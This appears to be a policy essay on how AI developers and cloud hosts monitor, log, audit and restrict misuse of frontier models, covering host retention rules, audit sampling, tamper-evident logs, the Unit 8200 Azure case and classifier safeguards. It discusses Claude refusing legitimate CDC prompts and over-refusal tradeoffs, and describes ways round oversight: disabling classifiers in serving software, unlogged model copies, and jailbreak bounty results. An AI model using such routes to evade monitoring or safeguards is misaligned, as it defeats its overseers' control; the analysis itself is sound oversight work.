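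Warning the customer should work well when the customer wants to catch the culprit. A bank, for example, would want to know if a thief was using its account or an AI agent had broken into a database. It works badly when management ordered the prohibited use, because the warning goes to the people responsible. Anthropic's examples of what the systems look for also don't include surveillance, although the list may not be complete.

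In August, OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early customers. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer. OpenAI's staff cannot read the conversations, but a customer can choose to share them in an appeal.

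That gives OpenAI some leverage without giving it access. If it suspends a customer after a severe alert, a customer with an innocent explanation has a strong reason to open its logs, and one that refuses stays suspended. A contract could also require the customer to show the relevant conversations to an outside auditor after, say, two severe alerts in a month. Nothing in OpenAI's announcement suggests that it has the right to require such an audit.

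Both systems need software that can read the traffic and a developer or host that can act on the result. A customer running a model on its own servers could keep the same logs, but the developer would receive no alerts unless the customer agreed to send them.

### How many requests an auditor has to read

An auditor with access to a log of millions of requests cannot read them all. The obvious solution is to read a random sample, and the auditor can calculate how large it has to be with simple arithmetic.

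Let p be the share of requests that are prohibited. A request picked at random is then lawful with probability 1 − p, and n such requests are all lawful with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 request in 100,000 is prohibited, a sample of 10,000 requests has about a 9.5% chance of containing a violation. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor needs a sample of about 300,000. At one minute per request, reading them would take 5,000 hours, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work.

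If a share p of a customer's requests is prohibited, an auditor must read about 3/p randomly chosen requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one prohibited request. An auditor who reads 10,000 requests and finds none can therefore be fairly confident that the prohibited share is below 3 in 10,000. If the customer sent 10 million requests, up to 3,000 of them could still be prohibited.

The calculation so far assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. If the auditor recognises only a fraction r, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − rp)^n, and the sample has to grow by a factor of 1/r. The last column of the table assumes that the auditor recognises one violation in five.

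| Share of requests prohibited | Chance that 10,000 requests include a violation | Sample for a 95% chance, all recognised | Sample for a 95% chance, one in five recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 300 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 | 1.5 million |

Software can screen requests first, so that people read only the ones it flags. If it wrongly flags 1 lawful request in 1,000, a sample of 300,000 would yield about 300 false alarms and an average of three real violations, which one person could check in a week or two. Large samples are therefore practical, provided that the software can recognise violations.

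Auditors often won't recognise prohibited surveillance requests, because these can look just like a call centre's. The chance of recognising one, r, may then be close to zero, and no sample is large enough to make up for that. For example, if an agency mainly analyses intercepted calls and a tenth of its requests are prohibited, a random sample of 30 will almost certainly include at least one prohibited request, but the auditor may read it without noticing anything wrong.

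Some misuse also can't be detected from any single request. In an example that Channel Insider attributes to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Anthropic gives the same reason for storing data, arguing that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it isn't enough.

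Random samples are very bad at catching misuse that is split across requests. Suppose a log holds 10 million requests, 100 of them prohibited, and an auditor reads a random 300,000, or 3%. If each violation is recognisable alone, the chance of finding at least one is 95%. If the 100 requests instead form 50 pairs, and a pair looks suspicious only to someone who reads both halves, the chance drops to about 4%, because each pair has a 0.09% chance of both halves being sampled. The auditor would do better to pick whole accounts or projects and read everything in them.

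Usage data can help an auditor choose which requests to read first, though they can't prove what the requests were for. If the auditor uses volumes and times to pick out 1% of the traffic, and that 1% contains all the prohibited requests, then 1 in 1,000 of the selected requests is prohibited, compared with 1 in 100,000 overall. The auditor can then read 3,000 requests instead of 300,000.

### Logs that reveal tampering

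A sample is worth little if the customer has removed the incriminating requests from the log. Hash-chained logs make that harder.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text that gives the same one. In a hash-chained log, the software computes the hash of each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

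hash of entry 5,000 = H(entry 5,000, hash of entry 4,999)

If the customer later edits entry 5,000 in the log, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The customer could recompute them all in very little time. To make such edits detectable, the customer has to regularly give the latest hash to someone else, such as the developer or an auditor. The developer can't read any prompts from the hash. If an auditor recomputes the chain months later and the result doesn't match the hash the customer handed over at the time, the customer has changed something.

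A customer that sends a hash of its log every night can still alter that day's entries beforehand. Sending a hash every few minutes would leave less time to alter them.

An auditor needs the whole log to recompute a plain hash chain. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes of entries in pairs until only one is left. In a log of 10 million entries, the customer can prove that an entry belongs to the log by revealing it and about 24 hashes, so an auditor can sample 10,000 requests without seeing the others. The customer has to hand over the final hash before the auditor picks the entries. Otherwise, the customer could prepare a clean log after learning which entries the auditor wanted.

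None of this detects a request that the customer never logged. A customer could send ordinary work through the logging software and intercepted calls through a second copy of the model that keeps no log, and the chain would still pass verification.

To find requests missing from the log, the auditor needs a count that the customer doesn't control. On a partner's cloud, the host's bill provides one. If the host charged for 12 million requests and the log contains 11.5 million, the customer has to explain the missing 500,000. On the customer's own servers, the same people usually run the model, write the log and report the total, so the log and the total will match even if both are wrong. A program inside a trusted execution environment could keep its own count, if the customer had no other way to run the model.

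A hash chain also doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was written. If an analyst records that everyone on a call consented, the auditor can confirm that nobody has edited the entry since, but would still have to ask the people on the call whether they consented.

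## Abuse monitoring and suspension by the cloud host

On a partner's cloud, the host's computers process every prompt, so the host can scan prompts, keep copies and let its staff read them, even when the developer sees none of them. How much of this it does depends on its contract with the customer and, since June 2026, largely on which model the customer uses.

### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft check

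The least intrusive check is a classifier that scores each prompt and output as it passes through and keeps no copy. It can't catch misuse that looks suspicious only when many requests are viewed together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. To catch this, someone has to store the requests and compare them.

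Amazon Bedrock stores little data from older models. With Claude Opus 4.8, for example, AWS retains no prompts or outputs, whatever settings the customer has chosen. The main exception is apparent child sexual abuse imagery, which AWS may store, review and report. With OpenAI's models, apart from the open-weight ones, a classifier flags some prompts and outputs, which AWS stores for up to 30 days and analyses automatically. With Claude Fable, AWS stores all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and its staff may read those that a classifier flags.

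AWS had earlier required Fable customers on Bedrock to share their data with Anthropic. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), no model developer had received customers' prompts through Bedrock before. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, complained that customers had paid for a neutral intermediary between themselves and the developers. By September, AWS had removed the data transfer from its terms, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

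Anthropic may still learn something about who uses Claude on Bedrock. In June, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a new clause that lets AWS tell Anthropic about metadata in requests so that Anthropic can attribute usage.

Google Cloud has different rules for three groups of models. For most of its own models, it runs classifiers and may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, while authorised employees can read them. Customers with a master agreement, a separate contract typical of large companies, are exempt from this logging by default. In August, other customers could also apply for an exemption through a form, but Google Cloud's current rules no longer include that option.

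A second set of rules covers one Gemini model with looser restrictions on cybersecurity work. Google may log everything sent to the model for up to 30 days, but it keeps the logs inside the customer's environment. Google staff cannot read them if the customer has a master agreement.

The strictest rules apply to the most capable models that Google Cloud hosts from other developers, including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, it stores them outside the customer's account and may have staff review them, regardless of any earlier agreement with the customer. Companies that resell these models must impose equivalent terms on their own customers and give Google the right to enforce them.

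The requirement to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both can be true if Anthropic's software examines the logs there, and Google Cloud says that developers run automated tools on the logged data.

Microsoft's rules depend on who runs the model. Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on Foundry. It scans all their prompts and outputs, and may select a sample for review when it detects signs of abuse. It stores prompts and outputs only for human review, and its description of how Foundry handles data doesn't include a time limit for keeping them.

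Microsoft provides the login and access controls for Claude on Foundry, but Anthropic operates the model, so the service is closer to Anthropic's own than to Bedrock. Microsoft gives Anthropic the customer's contact details and usage volume, and Anthropic processes the prompts. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's safety staff may review flagged content outside Azure even when the customer has chosen the Azure-hosted version. InfoQ also quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude on Foundry because of how it handles data.

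| Service and model | What the operator stores | Who may read it | Who can opt out | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing, apart from suspected child abuse imagery | AWS staff, for that imagery | No need | No prompts or outputs |
| Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS describes only automated analysis | Eligible customers, on request | No prompts or outputs |
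| Bedrock, Claude Fable | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff, if flagged | Customers eligible for Anthropic's programme | No prompts or outputs |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Google staff | Customers with a master agreement, by default | Google is the developer |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable 5 | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google staff; Anthropic under its own rules | Projects that Anthropic approves | Prompts and outputs |
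| Foundry, OpenAI's models | A sample of suspicious traffic | Microsoft staff, if software is unsure | Customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme, after approval | No prompts or outputs |
| Foundry, Claude Fable | All traffic, 30 days | Anthropic staff, if flagged | Customers eligible for Anthropic's programme | Everything, since it runs the model |

In the table, "Anthropic's programme" refers to the programme that will let customers keep monitoring logs in their own cloud accounts. Until December 31, 2026, AWS retains nothing from eligible customers who use Fable.

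These exemptions mostly go to large customers. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, so a small start-up usually can't apply. There are decent reasons to favour large customers. A bank, for example, has more secrets than a start-up, and the host already knows who the bank is. But large organisations can also do more harm with a model, and they are the customers most likely to have arranged for nobody at the host to read their prompts.

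For the newest models, Google requires the developer's approval before granting an exemption, and AWS decides each case together with the developer. Anthropic can therefore object to an exemption that would leave nobody reading a customer's prompts, even when it cannot read them itself.

### From a flag to a suspension

Microsoft describes its procedure in more detail than the other two hosts do, so an example can show what would happen. Suppose a software company sells a transcription tool built on an OpenAI model in Foundry, and a detective agency uses it to transcribe illegally recorded phone calls.

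A classifier first scores each transcript for harmful content. It may flag a recording in which someone threatens to kill their neighbour, but a call about dinner contains nothing harmful to flag, even though recording it was just as illegal.

A single flag rarely matters because Microsoft's software looks for patterns. It gives more weight to frequent or severe flags and to signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A detective agency that only wants transcripts has no need to bypass them.

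If the pattern looks serious enough, another AI model reviews a sample of the prompts and outputs. When that model is not confident, a Microsoft employee may read them on a secured workstation with a manager's approval. The employee might see a dozen violent conversations without knowing who recorded them. The customer could be a crisis hotline or a police force with a warrant. AWS concedes that safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need, and gives the example of police analysts who review threatening messages.

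If Microsoft concludes that there was abuse, it emails its customer, the software company. The customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem, unless the abuse is severe or recurring. The software company may not have known about the recordings. It can close the detective agency's account, tell Microsoft it has done so and keep using the service.

AWS sends its questions to the email address on the account and may suspend a customer that does not reply, so a customer can lose access because nobody checks that inbox. Google can suspend a customer's access to Google Cloud services, not just to the model. This is a much bigger threat to a company that also runs its website and payroll there, which might make Google hesitate to do it.

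None of the three hosts describes a formal appeal in its monitoring rules. Customers mainly make their case by replying to the email before the suspension. Afterwards, a large customer can call its account manager, while a small one may have to contact general support.

Microsoft's software may still check prompts as they arrive from customers exempt from human review, but Microsoft does not store those prompts for reviewers, and it acknowledges that detection may be less accurate as a result. If the automated checks suggest severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit access or ask the customer to turn human review back on, and a customer that refuses risks losing the service.

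OpenAI has no role in this procedure, and Microsoft does not say it would tell OpenAI about a suspension. A customer that lost access on Azure could perhaps open an account on Bedrock the same week and use a similar OpenAI model there.

### Unit 8200 and Azure

In the 2025 case involving Israel's Ministry of Defense, the first warning came from journalists instead of a classifier.

+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with The Guardian and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. It reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had run out of room to store intercepted phone calls. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to record almost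 everyone in the West Bank and Gaza.

In late 2021, Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate area within Azure. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit daily to build it. Several Israeli sources said the aim was to store "a million calls an hour". By July 2025, according to the leaked documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. The journalists could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

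Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks. Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. The army said Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement three months earlier that it supplied the ministry with cloud and AI services.

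In that earlier statement, Microsoft had also said that it could not see customers' own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Neither limitation explains why its first review missed the recordings, because they were reportedly on Microsoft's servers.

A better explanation may be that some employees knew more than headquarters did. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the unit had given executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary fairly clear hints by telling them it was running out of space for audio files. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Microsoft had investigated whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, and several managers in its governance department left after the investigation. Microsoft declined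 to comment on the report.

The law firm Covington & Burling carried out the second review with help from a technical consultant. The storage and AI records that Smith cited would have proved little if the journalists had not already alleged what the data was, where it was and who owned it. The reviewers only had to check whether Microsoft's accounts, emails and internal documents were consistent with those allegations.

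Microsoft also required fairly little proof. It disabled the subscriptions without showing that any particular file contained an intercepted call, and left it to the ministry to show that its use had complied with the terms. Microsoft has not said whether the ministry tried. A developer in Anthropic's position could suspend a customer on similar evidence, but it would usually have only the usage figures, because its engineers would not have spent years in daily contact with the customer and there would be no emails to search.

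Microsoft did not suspend Unit 8200's access until 50 days after The Guardian's article. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, according to an extract from The Guardian published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft may therefore have cut off access to storage that the unit had already emptied. Intelligence sources cited in the extract said that the unit planned to transfer the recordings to AWS. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

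Microsoft's review left open what the data contained and how the military used it, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Microsoft has not publicly established whether its AI services transcribed or translated the calls, as The Guardian reported. In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF complained that Microsoft had still not said exactly which services it had suspended. Globes reported that the investigation had also found other military units whose use Microsoft considered a breach, but Microsoft's final summary does not cover them.

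Microsoft has since promised five reforms, none of which involves reading customers' content. It will examine national security contracts more closely before signing them, and employees can now report concerns anonymously to a group that deals with misuse of its technology. It is also reviewing how it oversees security clearances outside the US. That review could matter a great deal because an employee with a clearance may know exactly what a military customer is doing and be forbidden to tell anyone at headquarters.

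### Whether the host will act

Microsoft had good commercial reasons not to investigate too closely. In 2023 it estimated that its partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to documents that +972 Magazine described. By the time it acted, employees had disrupted its annual conference and 60 investors had demanded a review of how it monitored misuse. A customer that brings in as much money but attracts less press coverage might never face an investigation.

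Microsoft also seems to have lost business by enforcing its rules. Globes reported that Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, and that the ministry wanted a smaller contract with Microsoft from the end of 2026.

Some hosts may have promised not to enforce their rules. In October 2025, The Guardian reported on Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. According to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the companies cannot suspend Israel's access even if it violates their terms of service. Google disputed the newspaper's account. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* (2025) said that Google's terms of service and acceptable-use policy govern the contract, and that a tender document is not the same as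 the final agreement.

If a customer with such a contract used Claude to analyse intercepted calls, Anthropic could invoke its contractual right to suspend access. But if The Guardian is right, Google would have to break its promise to the customer to carry out the suspension. If Google refused, Anthropic could sue, if their own agreement allows it, or threaten to withdraw Claude from Google's cloud. The threat would not be very credible, because withdrawing would cut off thousands of lawful customers and Anthropic would lose their fees.

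Hosts do act quickly when a developer wants to withdraw a model from everyone. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all customers' access to it and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. InfoQ reports that Anthropic cited a US government export control directive. AWS did not have to single out a valued customer or judge anyone's conduct, and it could cite the directive as its reason.

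A developer has more leverage before it releases a model than afterward. When Anthropic made human review a condition of access to Fable, it did not have to accuse anyone, and AWS could tell each customer that the rule applied to all. But Anthropic can only insist that AWS staff review suspicious prompts. If they find a violation by an important customer and decide not to act on it, Anthropic may never find out.

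### Why customers want hosts to see less

Many customers have good reasons to keep their prompts from the host. A company's prompts may contain source code, unpublished financial results or plans for a takeover. Microsoft, itself a cloud host, limited its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 while its lawyers examined Anthropic's data retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

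Lawyers also worry about attorney-client privilege, which generally stops the other side in a lawsuit from demanding to see communications between lawyer and client. A client can lose this protection by sharing the communications with outsiders, and it is not obvious how a court would treat a prompt that an AWS employee had read. Anthropic found that many customers in regulated industries have strict rules about who may see privileged material, non-public information or reports on drug safety. These customers accepted that a person should check suspicious activity, but wanted one of their own employees to do it.

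Hospitals face a similar problem. US health privacy law requires them to have a contract with each company that handles patient records for them. When Fable 5 launched on Bedrock, one user quoted by InfoQ already had such a contract with AWS and asked how to get one with Anthropic. AWS later decided to do the reviewing itself, which probably solved this problem but left Anthropic dependent on AWS.

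These arguments are stronger against storing everything and letting people read it than against using a classifier that keeps no copy or limiting review to a few flagged prompts. Hosts can also restrict who reads the material. Microsoft, for example, uses only reviewers located in the European Economic Area for OpenAI's models deployed there. This helps with privacy, but it would not satisfy a company worried about Microsoft as a competitor.

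State secrets are harder to accommodate. Few governments would let a foreign company's employees read intelligence files, and a court could order the host to hand over any stored copy. Farris raised this concern about European customers' prompts, which US authorities might be able to demand from Anthropic. According to +972 Magazine, Israeli officials likewise warned that foreign courts might force cloud providers to surrender data from Unit 8200's project over suspected human rights violations.

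A government could let the host's cleared employees review flagged prompts, and this approach might also work for a service such as OpenAI's classified cloud deployment. But the government decides who gets a clearance and what cleared employees may repeat. Reviewers may also have divided loyalties. Microsoft's investigation reportedly examined whether some of its Israeli employees felt torn between the company and the military.

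## Restrictions built into the model and its serving software

A government that won't let outsiders read its prompts may still accept a model that refuses some of them. Refusing requires no reviewer, stored log or connection to the developer, so in principle it works even on an air-gapped network. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests and supply safety classifiers that run beside it. Both restrictions are most useful against requests that are dangerous whoever makes them, such as questions about building biological weapons, and much weaker against surveillance.

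### Refusals learned in training

A developer teaches a model to refuse by training it on examples of requests it should turn down. This training changes the model's weights, so every copy has the same refusals, and no separate setting lets an administrator switch them off.

A customer that can read and alter the weights can train the model further, which can weaken its refusals, sometimes by accident. Some of Mistral AI's customers have that access. Customers who use Claude through Bedrock, or whose copy of a model is readable only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), can retrain the model only if the developer or host offers retraining as a service.

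The developer can't change the refusals in a copy it has already handed over. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a replacement model has to pass tests that imitate real work before the Department of War uses it, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests. The department could presumably reject a replacement that refused too many requests and keep the old model.

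### Classifiers that run beside the model

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes using this list to generate a large set of artificial examples and training the classifiers on them. To change what a classifier blocks, Anthropic rewrites the list, generates new examples and retrains the classifier. This took several weeks for the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

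A classifier can block content only if the serving software, which passes prompts to the model and returns its answers, consults the classifier and acts on its score. Whoever administers that software can skip the check or raise the score needed for a block without changing the weights. A developer with no access to the machine would not notice unless the hardware could prove that the classifier was running.

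| | Trained refusals | Classifier beside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can disable it on a partner's cloud | Host, if it can retrain the weights | Host |
| Who can disable it on the customer's machine | Customer, if it can alter the weights | Customer, unless the serving software is locked |
| Who can retrain it | Anyone who can alter the weights | Developer; the customer could also train a substitute |
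| How the developer updates it | Trains a replacement model | Supplies a new classifier |
| Who installs the update | Whoever administers the system | Whoever administers the system |

The public and restricted versions of Anthropic's most capable models differ mainly in their classifiers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A customer that ran Fable on its own servers and removed the classifiers would therefore have something close to Mythos.

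Anthropic could reduce this risk by training the restrictions into the weights, which are harder to alter than a setting. But it would then need a separate model for each type of customer, like the one it already has for national security users, Claude Gov.

Classifiers are easier to update, at least while the developer or a cooperative host runs the service. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and their report led to the export controls that took the model offline. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic restored the model on July 1, less than three weeks after withdrawing it.

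If a customer had been running Fable 5 on an air-gapped network, Anthropic could not have withdrawn that copy or installed the new classifier. The customer might also have declined the update, because the new classifier raises more false alarms during routine programming.

### What the newest classifiers block

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Testers were offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. They had eight questions, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI graders compared the answers with those of a model without safeguards. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if its answers to more than five of the eight questions were at least half as detailed as that model's.

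| Version | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

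The production version is cheap because of its first stage, a very simple classifier called a probe. The probe reads numbers that the guarded model computes internally while it writes an answer. The model has to compute them anyway, so reading them costs almost nothing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. For that traffic, the system combines the two scores:

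final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The first stage can afford many false alarms because they lead only to a second check, as Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains.

The original 2025 system added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. If the previous generation in the table added about the same cost, the production version adds less than 1%. Cost is therefore a poor reason to leave classifiers out of a model that runs on a customer's machine. But the probe must be on the same machine as the model, and it works only with the model whose internal numbers it was trained on.

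The refusal figure comes from a month in which the system scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking them. It would have refused 5 in 10,000. Some of those requests may have violated the policy, so 5 in 10,000 is an upper limit on the rate of wrongful refusals.

The evidence on robustness is good but weaker than it looks. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version, and none found a strategy that got the model to answer all eight questions. But finding one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts doesn't establish that this version is more robust than the previous generation. At that generation's rate, the same number of attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one.

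Testers make many failed attempts while developing a single strategy, so one success in 198,000 attempts also doesn't mean the system stops all but one attack in 198,000. A separate test used about 7,000 recorded attempts to get weapons information. The probe alone let roughly 1.4% of them succeed, and adding the second classifier reduced this further. Because the attempts were recorded, nobody could adapt them to the new defence, as a determined attacker would. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

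Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that an earlier nuclear weapons classifier, built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, caught 94.8% of harmful queries and raised no false alarms in testing. The test used only a few hundred artificial prompts, so the true false-alarm rate could still have been around 1%, or 20 times the production version's refusal rate.

### Why the refusal rate depends on the setting

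A developer can make a classifier miss fewer harmful requests by letting it block more requests overall. Anthropic calls the extra blocked requests a "safety margin", and it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions. When a classifier fires, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, so up to 5% did. That share is hard to compare with 0.05% of requests because a session can contain many requests, but the burden on users was clearly greater.

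Anthropic has since narrowed the blocks. The August update reduced switches over biology questions by about 85%. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. But some of that reduction came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 warns that the classifiers will still block some benign requests. Two outside organisations and the security company Gray Swan tested the new cybersecurity safeguards and found no critical way around them.

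*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* notes that any test of Fable 5 with its classifiers on measures a system that can change, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. In a copy on a customer's own servers, the classifiers would instead stay as they were on the day of delivery and keep any mistakes that Anthropic had since corrected elsewhere.

### The same location records, authorised or prohibited

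None of these figures measure how well a classifier detects prohibited surveillance. Weapons questions are easier to classify because detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, whereas the same text about surveillance can be harmless or prohibited.

Suppose a customer uploads two weeks of location records from one phone and asks a model to summarise where the owner sleeps, works and spends the evenings. The customer might be a fitness app whose user asked for the summary, or a private detective working for a jealous husband. Anthropic's usage policy allows the app's request and prohibits the detective's. To tell them apart, the model would need to know whose phone it was and whether the owner had agreed, but the records contain neither fact.

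A better classifier doesn't solve this. Let a be the share of authorised requests that it blocks and b the share of prohibited ones. If both groups contain the same texts in the same proportions, the classifier gives them the same scores, so

a = b

at every setting. To stop 90% of the prohibited summaries, it would also have to block 90% of the authorised ones. Reading the model's internal numbers doesn't help, because the model computes them from the same text.

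In practice the two groups differ a little. For example, a detective might mention the husband, which a classifier can catch. The customer could also attach a consent form, but the model cannot ask the phone's owner whether the signature is real. The developer could connect the model to a register of people who have consented, which would help if an independent organisation kept it. If the customer kept it, the model would again be relying on the customer's word.

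Where Anthropic can see how people use Claude, its investigators can look beyond a single request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 they identified and disrupted operations that included systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. The operators used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Trained refusals and classifiers evidently did not remove the need for investigators, and Anthropic would have had none on a customer's closed network.

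### Claude Gov's risk scores

Claude Gov has one safeguard that could support such an investigation, the monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor only keeps a record, which Anthropic cannot read. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The scores can therefore help only if someone in the government, or at a contractor running the system, reads them and wants to act. An internal inspector could use them to choose which prompts to examine. If the department's leadership had approved a prohibited project, it would learn nothing new from the scores, and Anthropic would still not know about the project.

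A recent Anthropic technique suggests how much such scores can reveal. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation immediately after responding. The software adds a short instruction, and the model returns the type of possible harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of the other conversations.

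Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful. At those rates, self-assessment would flag 780 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the flags would be correct. The flags would help a reviewer decide what to read first, but they are far too inaccurate for automatic blocking. The rates also come from comparing self-assessment with another AI system's judgement, which may be wrong about who has permission to do what.

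Self-assessment needs no second model, so it would be fairly easy to include with a model that a customer runs. But retraining the model to refuse less might also change how it assesses itself, and the developer would see the assessments only if the customer sent them.

Scores are even harder to interpret for a military customer. Anthropic's terms for the department permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, so a prompt that looks alarming in a commercial account could be routine in a military one. The same terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, but a request to translate one American's phone call might get a low score even if it was one of ten million such requests.

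### The CDC's refusals

The opposite mistake happened in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov.

The judge did not say which prompts these were, or whether trained refusals or classifiers caused the problem. It could arise because a scientist studying how a virus spreads may ask much the same questions as someone who wants to spread it. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

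Anthropic and its partners seem to have taken a while to fix this. In an email exchange with the Department of War that began in December 2025, Anthropic described the issue as "almost resolved". Nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC thought Anthropic had restricted the model maliciously or carelessly, or that the CDC was unhappy with the solution.

The CDC's questions were acceptable because of who was asking, and Anthropic could confirm this by talking to the agency. It can't check individually with every customer whose request the model refuses.

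### Verified access or one setting for everyone

Verified-access programmes formalise this kind of exception. A customer applies, the developer checks who it is and what it does, and approved customers get looser safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic was already letting some users work with models whose outputs its classifiers did not restrict.

Anthropic now runs two such programmes. The Cyber Verification Program is for defensive security work, and the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, is for professional research. Each loosens only the safeguards that get in the way of that work. A vaccine laboratory in the life sciences programme can ask Mythos about pathogens, but the usual restrictions on hacking still apply.

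Suppose 2,000 laboratories want help with advanced virology and two of them plan to misuse it. A single strict setting would stop those two but also turn away the 1,998 honest laboratories, while a single loose setting would serve all 2,000. A verification programme that approves 90% of honest applicants and mistakenly approves 10% of dishonest ones would serve about 1,800 honest laboratories, with a 19% chance of admitting at least one of the two dishonest ones. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much damage one laboratory could do.

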